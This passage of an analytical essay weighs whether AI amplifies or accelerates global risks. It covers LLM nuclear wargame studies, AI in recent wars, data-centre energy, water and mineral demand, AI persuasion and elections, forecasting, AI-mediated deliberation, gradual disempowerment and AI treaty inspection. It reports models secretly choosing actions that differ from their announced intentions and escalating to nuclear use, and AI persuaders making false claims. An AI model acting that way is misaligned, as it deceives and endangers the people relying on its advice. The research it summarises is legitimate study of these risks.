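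In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

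At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, the crisis escalated to threats of strategic attack, meaning attack on the other country's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to all-out war. When one side took any nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the options allowed one.

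GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply with the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another. He acknowledges that he can't be sure the deadline caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories.

The game's rules explain much of the results. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A player that fired first and alone could therefore win, whereas a real nuclear power could not if its enemy had nuclear-armed submarines. Some players were also told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne reports that models playing rising or declining powers always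 reasoned about acting before the balance shifted. This matches what the commitment problem predicts, but the models had more or less been instructed to reason that way.

A larger study with different rules found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Every model used them in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

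The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A game in Payne's study involved about 31 choices. If each choice carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. That is still far below 95 per cent, probably because of Payne's rules and the way each side reacted to the other.

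Jensen and colleagues also found the answers unstable. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real strategies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that the language of the question can also affect the answer, and that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The options offered matter as well. When the researchers allowed "none of the above" in questions about arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

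All this is weak evidence about what governments will do. No government has said it would let a language model decide on nuclear war, and a model playing a president faces no consequences. Real leaders have advisers who object, allies to consult and families who would die. Neither of the two 2026 studies tested people in the same scenarios, so nobody knows how officials would have scored. The experiments are better evidence about AI as an adviser. A staff officer who asked a model once, in English, might give the president an answer that the model would not repeat if asked again. This could mislead a government in a crisis, but asking several times and comparing the answers would expose much of the problem.

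### AI in recent wars

Armies have used AI in several recent conflicts, some of which involved nuclear-armed states. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones smuggled in on lorries. Ukrainian officials said that people flew the drones and AI took over if the signal failed. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and an attack on part of a nuclear deterrent is the kind of event that theorists of escalation fear most. Russia responded with heavy missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, similar to its earlier ones.

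A month earlier, India and Pakistan had fought for four days, both using large numbers of drones, before agreeing to a ceasefire. Indian officers later said that the army had used AI to combine intelligence and identify targets. If AI strongly pushed nuclear-armed rivals towards escalation, this war would have been a likely place for that to happen. But one case proves little, and American diplomacy and fear of nuclear war helped restrain both sides.

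The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The model's role in the operation is not publicly known. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that an Israeli AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The Israeli army disputed this account. If the account is accurate, human approval had become close to a formality. AI had no known part in starting the war in Gaza or spreading it to other countries.

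In these cases AI seems to have made attacks cheaper or faster, but there is no public evidence that it turned a limited conflict into a larger one. So far, that fits amplification better than acceleration. But the public record of a crisis can stay badly incomplete for decades. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet submarine under pressure from American warships was carrying a nuclear torpedo, and its captain may have come close to using it. This did not become widely known until 2002.

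## Whether AI worsens the strain on energy, water and minerals

Premise 4 is easier to test on resources than on war, because utilities meter electricity daily and governments record copper tonnage annually. AI adds to demand directly, through the electricity, water and minerals that data centres use, and indirectly, by changing how much everyone else uses. Hagens expects the indirect effect to be much larger.

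### Data centres and the world's electricity

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that they will use 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3 per cent of the total. A later IEA update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 TWh for 2025 and raises the 2030 projection only slightly, to 950 TWh. World electricity consumption grew by 3 per cent in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), so data centres' share that year was about 1.7 per cent.

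Data centres' electricity demand is projected to rise by 530 TWh from 2024 to 2030. *Data centre electricity demand growth* (D'Ambrosio, 2024) presents an IEA projection that total demand would grow by 6,760 TWh between 2023 and 2030. Data centres would account for about 8 per cent of that growth, or slightly more if both periods began in the same year. The IEA puts their share at less than 10 per cent and expects factories, electric vehicles and air conditioning to contribute more.

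AI accounts for only part of this, because data centres also handle email, video and banking. Researchers at the United Nations University attribute about a fifth of data centres' current electricity use to AI. According to Zawya, they expect that share to be 40 per cent in 2030, which would be about 380 TWh. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030. If they used a fifth of the total in 2025, they would use about 290 TWh in 2030. On either estimate, AI would use about 1 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030.

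The IEA's scenarios for data centre electricity use in 2035 range from about 700 TWh to more than 1,700 TWh, or 4.4 per cent of world demand. The low scenario assumes that AI adoption falls short of expectations and supply chains delay construction, while the high one assumes that AI spreads faster and supply bottlenecks ease.

### The pause in Texas

Data centres cluster in a few places, so they can overload a local grid even though they use a small share of the world's electricity. They will account for nearly half the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030, according to Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030*. A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, while power stations and transmission lines usually take longer.

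On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid until regulators had audited them. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that large users had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The highest demand Texas had ever recorded was 91 gigawatts, on 22 July, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026).

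The queue greatly overstates how much will be built, since developers can request power for projects that never go ahead. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects needing 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded projects needing 302.2 gigawatts from its first study. But even the top tier would equal 73 per cent of the state's record demand.

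The pause is evidence against premise 4, because a government acted before the shortage arrived and without waiting for other states, although less than a year earlier Abbott had called Texas the country's AI epicentre. Restraint is easier here than with carbon emissions, because the Texan grid still benefits if a developer moves to Oklahoma. New York had begun a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

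The Texas pause might not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or data centres that generate all their own power, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). State officials paused environmental permits in September and resumed them in November, before ERCOT had published its findings, though by 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. Abbott has since lost the governorship to Gina Hinojosa, who promises a moratorium when she takes office in January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

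Data centre developers who generate their own power mostly burn gas. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plant may supply data centres by 2030, mainly in the United States. It also estimates that reliable supply requires building 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than a data centre needs. On-site generation relieves the local grid but adds to emissions, which no state can limit on its own.

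### How much water data centres use

The most widely quoted water figures come from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), published by the United Nations University. According to The Business Standard's *AI data centres could use as much water as 1.3 billion people*, it puts the water footprint of data centres' electricity in 2030 at 9.3 trillion litres, about double the present 4.5 trillion. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a United Nations press release, compares the 2030 figure to the basic domestic water needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa.

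The comparison assumes a very low standard of need, about 20 litres per person a day. An American uses around 300 litres a day at home, so the same 9.3 trillion litres would supply about 85 million Americans. People withdraw roughly 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water a year, mostly for farming, and 9.3 trillion is less than a quarter of 1 per cent of that. The true share is somewhat higher, because much of the water people withdraw flows back into rivers, while a water footprint usually includes only water that does not return.

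Most of the water footprint of data centres comes from generating their electricity, far from the sites themselves. The footprint is about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour and depends mainly on how power companies generate the electricity. The US Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023, while generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion. Switching from coal or gas to wind and solar power would therefore save more water than better cooling could.

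On-site water use can still matter a great deal to a dry town. Corpus Christi, on the Texan coast, has suffered severe droughts, and people there worry about supplying data centres as well as homes. Operators can save water through air cooling or by recirculating water, but air cooling in particular tends to use more electricity, which shifts the strain to the grid.

Communities often can't weigh this trade-off because they lack the figures. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that 95 per cent of the audited projects had answered the state's questions. But when ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers, only six projects agreed. Some developers did not want to reveal exact locations, so ERCOT offered to name only the county. Regulators will know more than before, but a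 town council may have to negotiate with a company without knowing how much energy and water it uses elsewhere.

### Copper, gallium and other minerals

Data centres need copper for wiring, silicon and gallium for electronics, and rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets and other components. *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, an investment newsletter from the Oregon Group, cites IEA projections of data centres' demand for these materials in 2030. The projected demand equals 2 per cent of the world's 2024 demand for copper and for silicon, 3 per cent for rare earths and 11 per cent for gallium. These figures cover all data centres, so AI's own share is smaller.

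Most of the growth in demand for minerals comes from sources other than AI. The National (2025) reported that lithium demand rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2024, mainly because of batteries, and that China's spending on its electricity grid had been the largest contributor to copper demand for two years. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes the growth in 2025 to batteries, grids, renewable energy and magnets. These technologies could also replace fossil fuels, so data centres compete for materials with efforts to cut emissions.

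Gallium is more worrying than copper, though the world uses far less of it. Producers recover it mainly as a by-product of refining aluminium and zinc, and they won't refine much more aluminium just because gallium has become expensive. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) reports that China refines 95 per cent of the world's supply. Copper miners can respond to higher prices, although slowly. The IEA expects copper mines to fall about 25 per cent short of demand in 2035, compared with 30 per cent in an earlier edition of its outlook, so the projected shortage has shrunk during the AI boom.

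### When efficiency increases consumption

AI could also save resources by making other industries more efficient, but some or all of the saving may be lost if those industries then produce more, which is known as the rebound effect. If AI cuts the energy a factory needs for each item by 20 per cent, for example, a 25 per cent rise in output would cancel the whole saving.

| Increase in output | Total energy used | Share of the saving lost |
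|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0% |
| 10% | 88 | 40% |
| 25% | 100 | 100% |
| 40% | 112 | 160% |

Only the last row, where total use rises, is the Jevons paradox. If energy is a small part of the price, this happens only when buyers respond very strongly to a price cut. If energy makes up a quarter of the factory's costs, a 20 per cent energy saving lowers its costs by only 5 per cent, and few products sell 40 per cent more after a 5 per cent price cut.

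AI also saves labour and time, so it could lower costs by much more than the energy saving alone. Schmachtenberger's example of the unprofitable mineral deposit relies on this kind of cost reduction. If copper sells for $10,000 a tonne, a deposit that costs $10,500 a tonne to mine is unprofitable. If AI cuts that cost by 8 per cent, to $9,660, a company can mine the deposit at a profit. But the new copper pushes the price down, and mines that were barely profitable may close. World extraction rises only by the extra copper that buyers want at the lower price, which is usually less than the new mine's output.

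AI's own electricity use looks much more like the Jevons paradox. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If efficiency improved tenfold that year, they did the equivalent of 15 times as much work. Some of the increase came from new uses such as video generation and agents, which can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. Efficiency probably doesn't explain all of the increase, since better models and heavy investment would have raised demand anyway.

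### Hagens's claim and the possible savings

The IEA's update provides the best available test of Hagens's claim that AI's indirect effect on consumption outweighs its own energy use. It combines task-by-task estimates of how much AI could raise productivity with a model of energy use, and finds that AI-driven growth could make world energy demand 1 to 4 per cent higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be.

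Hagens is right that AI's indirect effect on energy demand could be larger than its direct use. At the IEA's 2035 projection of 1,200 TWh, data centres would use about 4.3 exajoules (EJ), or 1 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. But the indirect effect is still modest. World energy demand grew by about 1.3 per cent in 2025, so an extra 1 to 4 per cent equals nine months to three years of growth at that rate. The estimate is small partly because the IEA expects AI to raise output mostly in office work and in rich countries, where growth needs relatively little energy. If cheap robots could build and mine, the estimate would be far too low.

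On his podcast, The Great Simplification, Hagens also asked why climate researchers weren't discussing whether AI could raise atmospheric carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million within a decade. The level was about 421 in 2023 and had been rising by roughly 2.5 a year. Reaching 500 by 2033 would require a rise of nearly 8 a year, about three times that rate, and a few per cent more energy demand would not come close to causing that.

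However, the IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 EJ by 2035, which is 3 per cent of final energy consumption and three times what data centres are likely to use that year. If the saved energy had average emissions per unit, the saving would avoid about 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with the 350 million tonnes the IEA expects data centres to emit. AI can also let existing power lines carry more electricity, which would save copper by postponing new lines, though the IEA does not give a figure for the copper saved.

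These savings depend on companies overcoming barriers to adoption. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills, and they also struggle with fragmented data. A rebound could also shrink the savings. A 40 per cent rebound, as in the second row of the table, would leave about 8 EJ. The savings and the extra growth are close enough in size that AI could either raise or lower energy demand overall. According to the IEA, energy policy and technology matter much more than the growth AI might bring.

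There is less evidence about AI in extraction. Invezz reports that AI helps oil and gas companies evaluate resources and reduce uncertainty before they drill. In 2019 ExxonMobil and Microsoft said that cloud computing and machine learning could help raise Exxon's output in the Permian Basin, the largest American oilfield, by up to 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. That is about 0.05 per cent of world oil production. If the extra output were all oil, burning it would release roughly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which is substantial for a single project. But the 50,000-barrel figure was a forecast by two companies promoting a deal, and it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of the other software.

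KoBold Metals uses AI to search for ore and is developing Mingomba, a large copper deposit in Zambia that geologists already knew about. It has aimed to start production there in the early 2030s. New mines have taken about 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, with most of that time spent on exploration and feasibility studies. AI might shorten those stages considerably, so although there is little sign of faster mining now, Hagens's claim could become more plausible in the 2030s.

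### Chips, rare earths and Taiwan

Scarcity becomes a geopolitical risk when one state can withhold something that another needs. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. AI was an explicit reason, but the restrictions came several weeks before ChatGPT appeared and had precedents. Western governments kept advanced technology from communist countries throughout the Cold War, and the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from leading chipmakers in 2020, largely over concerns about telephone networks.

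In 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals whose supply it dominates. Many analysts took this as retaliation for US chip controls. On 3 December 2024, a day after the US government tightened those controls again, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. AI helped to connect the disputes over chips and minerals, since rivalry over AI led to the chip controls, which in turn led to the mineral controls.

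AI plays a smaller part in the struggle over rare earths. China disrupted exports of them to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and it imposed export controls in April 2025 in response to President Trump's tariffs. Those controls soon disrupted car production, which has little to do with AI. American grievances are also old. Latitude Media mentions a report in which a House of Representatives committee accuses China of manipulating mineral prices for decades.

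Taiwan is the oldest of these disputes. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, and serious crises followed in the 1950s and 1990s. The world already depended on Taiwanese chips for phones and computers before the AI boom. AI has made Taiwan more important, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the chips that train the leading models. This could deter an invasion, which would probably stop the factories, or make control of the island more tempting. American export controls could weaken this deterrent, because China has less to lose if factories stop making chips it can't buy. There is no public evidence that Chinese leaders reason this way, and China still depends on Taiwan for many ordinary chips.

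The AI boom has caused a new shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of this memory, and producing it for AI leaves them less capacity to make memory for phones and laptops. So far the shortage has mostly raised prices and lengthened waits for companies, though American export controls have also limited China's access to this memory since December 2024.

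### Which resources AI accelerates

For the world's electricity, AI is close to a pure amplifier, and a weak one. Data centres' consumption grew by 12 per cent a year in the five years to 2024. Had that continued, it would have reached about 820 TWh in 2030, against the 945 TWh that the IEA projects. The faster growth therefore adds about 125 TWh, or 0.4 per cent of the world's electricity. (The older trend already included some AI, so AI's full contribution is nearer the 1 per cent given above.)

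In the United States, AI is accelerating the strain on the grid by increasing demand and by leaving grid operators less time to prepare. American electricity use hardly grew between 2007 and 2021, and data centres are now a main reason it is growing again. A new data centre can be ready before the lines that would supply it. Texas avoided an immediate crisis by making developers wait, but a delay helps only if companies build power stations and lines in the meantime.

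AI slightly amplifies global demand for water. Global water use has been growing by about 1 per cent a year, or roughly 200 trillion litres over five years, and growth in data centres' water footprint accounts for about 2 per cent of that increase. In dry areas, a single large project could bring a shortage forward by years, but nobody can say how often this happens while developers keep their figures private.

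Batteries, grids and motors were already driving up demand for copper and rare earths, and AI adds a few per cent to it, so here too AI amplifies an existing trend. AI is more likely to accelerate the strain on gallium, because data-centre demand is growing quickly and export controls can take effect overnight, while a new refinery takes years to build.

Global extraction of materials more than tripled between 1970 and 2024, from about 30 to 107 billion tonnes a year, and modern AI contributed to almost none of that growth. The IEA's estimate for energy suggests how much AI might change such trends. An extra 1 to 4 per cent, spread over ten years, would raise the growth rate by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year. Growth would stay faster only while AI kept spreading through the economy.

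## Whether AI makes public decision-making worse or better

AI could make up for some of the strain it puts on diplomacy and power grids if it also helped people govern better. According to premise 5 of the argument for acceleration, it will not help enough. Good public decisions need accurate information, deliberation that gives everyone affected a fair hearing, and leaders who answer to the public. AI could improve information and deliberation while making leaders less accountable.

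### Champion debaters against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

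The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
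| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost, but the AI's lead over them disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. At full speed, it sent almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down.

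Making more claims was more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also very bad at spotting falsehoods, and how strongly they suspected a partner of making things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The accuracy of a persuasive AI system therefore depends mostly on who builds and instructs it.

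AI doesn't always misinform people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which they talked people into them. They also cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that chatbots increase political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

Most of the effect faded among participants who answered again five to ten months later. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable. In the fourth experiment, participants who talked to AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. The point scale measures agreement with a policy, so a lasting two points can't be read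 as two votes in a hundred, which would matter in a close contest. Campaigns also can't pay voters to have a 14-minute conversation.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

So far, AI has affected elections much less than many people feared. According to Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 political uses of AI around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They estimated that the other 39 would each have cost at most a few hundred dollars to fake without AI. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) also concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 election results. The online version, *Don't Panic Yet*, explains that mass persuasion is hard with any tool, audiences are hard to reach, and politicians' own willingness to lie mattered more.

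The American midterms of November 2026 were a bigger test. Advertisers spent at least $187 million on AI-generated political ads, over 90 per cent of it supporting Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). One video showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that celebrated the 9/11 attacks. He still won, and his party won by a landslide. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that comparable spending in 2024 was about $50,000. Both totals are probably too low, because the researchers rely partly on disclaimers and news reports to find the ads, as Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains.

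Foreign governments' influence campaigns did no better. CNA cites an analysis that found three China-linked groups of accounts drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Russia tried AI-generated videos, but in KJZZ's *Former CISA Director Chris Krebs discusses the security of the midterm elections* (2026), Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, rated the vote as secure as any in recent years.

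The Republican defeat makes it unlikely that the ads had a large effect, though the party might have lost by more without them. But an ad that many viewers found absurd is very different from a patient conversation that answers each objection, and no national election has yet tested AI conversations on a large scale. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports a Republican operative's prediction that AI agents will eventually phone voters to persuade them.

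AI-generated fakes also do slower damage that doesn't show up in election results. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily worries less about people believing fakes than about dishonest politicians dismissing real recordings as fake. Every convincing fake makes that excuse more plausible, even to people who never saw the fake. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) summarises earlier research that likewise finds deepfakes more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of a candidate. If voters stop believing genuine evidence, they lose a way of holding leaders to account, even if no fake changes an election result.

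### AI wins a forecasting tournament

AI has made faster progress at predicting events. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

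An AI's tournament win doesn't prove that it has caught up with professional forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Still, he now considers AI close to human performance, though he didn't a year earlier. He says AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

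Governments mostly need a harder kind of forecast, one that compares what will happen if they adopt a policy with what will happen if they don't. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts think AI has improved since then but remains behind the top superforecasters.

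Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government about cause and effect. Suppose ministers ban an AI product only when they have secret evidence of danger. A forecaster could correctly predict more accidents in years with a ban than in years without one, even though the bans prevent accidents. If the government lifted a ban because of that forecast, there would be more accidents.

Forecasting has a great advantage over persuasion as a source of public information because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A government could publish forecasts from its human and AI advisers so that voters could later see how accurate they were. This works less well for rare catastrophes such as nuclear war, because even a good estimate of their probability is almost impossible to check.

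### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI as a mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public discussion. Participants in small groups write their opinions on a political question. One AI model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how much each member would endorse them. The group then criticises the best draft, and the system revises it.

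The study involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of a human mediator about 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Their views had often moved closer together by the end. The results also held in a virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the British population. But the preference was modest, since 50 per cent would mean no preference at all. The human mediators were also ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show how AI compares with a skilled diplomat.

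Agreement is also not always what a group needs. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A group can also reach agreement by making its statement vaguer. For example, almost every government would endorse the sentence "AI should be safe and benefit everyone". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the original experiment, suggests a more useful result, in which the system sets out the group's agreements and remaining disputes as an agenda for the next discussion.

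The machine is also limited to what its participants already know, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so a misinformed group could unite behind a mistake.

Later work has tried to include more people. AI can summarise thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time but might lose part of the benefit of deliberation. People who argue with each other may change their minds or understand why they lost, and a citizen whose AI representative argued for them has less reason to accept the result.

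Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) proposes linking such discussions to computer models of, for example, an energy system, so that participants can see the consequences of an idea while they debate it. The commentary presents improved policy as a hypothesis that still needs evidence.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Better advice and fairer discussion make little difference if leaders can ignore the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could allow leaders to do this without any sudden takeover.

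They first describe two ways people keep a state serving their interests. Citizens control it openly, for example by voting, and they influence it because it needs their cooperation. Workers pay taxes, officials carry out laws, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. In August 1991, for instance, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

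AI could remove this need in several steps. If it does most of the work, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits and loses a reason to invest in its people. If it also runs surveillance and weapons, rulers depend less on the loyalty of soldiers and can stop protests before they grow. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice and to draft laws that few people could understand. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens.

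They expect competition to keep the process going. A state that insists on human officials and soldiers could fall behind one that doesn't, which is premise 3 applied to government. Companies that profit from automation could also use their wealth to influence the rules, as owners of AI companies already do. In the worst case, people lose any ability to direct resources or events, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

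I think the best reply is that political rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after finding large oilfields in 1969 because its parliament, courts and free press were already strong. It put much of the revenue into a public fund under rules that politicians find hard to break. If citizens used the influence they have now to secure similar rules for AI profits, they might keep control of the state after it stopped needing their work.

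But Norway still relies on Norwegians to run its ministries and police its streets, and most Norwegians work and pay tax. Pensioners also have the support of workers who expect to grow old. Neither example shows what would happen if a government could do without nearly everyone. The reply is strongest for established democracies that act early, and much weaker for people living under autocrats, who have no comparable rights to preserve.

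*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and one of Kasirzadeh's, points out that both assume uninterrupted AI progress. If AI stalls before it can replace most workers, states will go on needing them. There is no sign yet that the American state can do without its workers. Labour still receives about 60 per cent of national income, and taxes on wages and other personal income provide more than four fifths of federal revenue. A sustained fall in those shares would be an early warning that this is changing, particularly if voters' influence over policy fell too.

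### Inspectors that can keep secrets

AI might support restraint most directly by helping rivals check each other's compliance with treaties. Suppose a treaty limits large data centres, and inspectors must find five hidden ones among 10,000 industrial sites. An AI system that studies satellite images and electricity records detects each hidden centre 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sites. It would flag about 104 sites, about 100 of them wrongly, but inspectors could visit 104 sites far more easily than 10,000. If the system's misses are independent, the chance of finding all five centres is only 59 per cent, but the chance of finding at least one, which is enough to expose the cheating, is over 99.9 per cent.

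These numbers are invented. A state that knew how the system worked could disguise all five sites in the same way. AI can reduce the work of searching, but it can't compel a government to admit inspectors, so the treaty would have to give them the right to visit.

AI might help more with the problem Carlsmith raises, that an inspector who reads a company's algorithms could leak them. An AI inspector could examine the code in a sealed room, report only whether it broke the rules, and then be deleted. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar idea for nuclear disarmament from 1996 to 2002, with devices that would measure a warhead behind a screen and show only a pass or a fail. They never used the devices in a treaty. Such schemes are hard partly because each side must trust equipment the other might have tampered with, and hidden behaviour in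 an AI model could be harder to find than a fault in a radiation detector.

AI could also help rivals find terms they can both accept. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators wrote a single draft, collected Egyptian and Israeli criticisms, and revised it more than 20 times in 13 days. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, follows much the same procedure, and an AI system could test many more drafts than human mediators can. But a drafting system could not offer both countries generous aid, as the Americans could.

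In the late 1970s, delegates to talks on the law of the sea disagreed over how to share the profits of mining the ocean floor. A computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave them common estimates of costs and revenues, which helped them settle the financial terms. The United States then refused to sign the treaty in 1982, after a new president objected to its mining rules. Good estimates can help negotiators find a deal, but a government may still not want it. Estimates also can't solve a commitment problem, in which a rising power's promises are not credible however they are worded. Reliable inspection could help with that problem, but only if it also limited how quickly power shifted.

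### Who would use these tools

The people who gain most from a tool tend to adopt it first. Hedge funds are the quickest buyers of AI forecasts, according to a founder of Preseen quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, though a rival company, Mantic, has also worked for the British government. Political campaigns quickly funded AI ads. Meanwhile, the American government cut its election protection teams in 2025, CNA reports. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between federal officials, the states and technology companies before the midterms.

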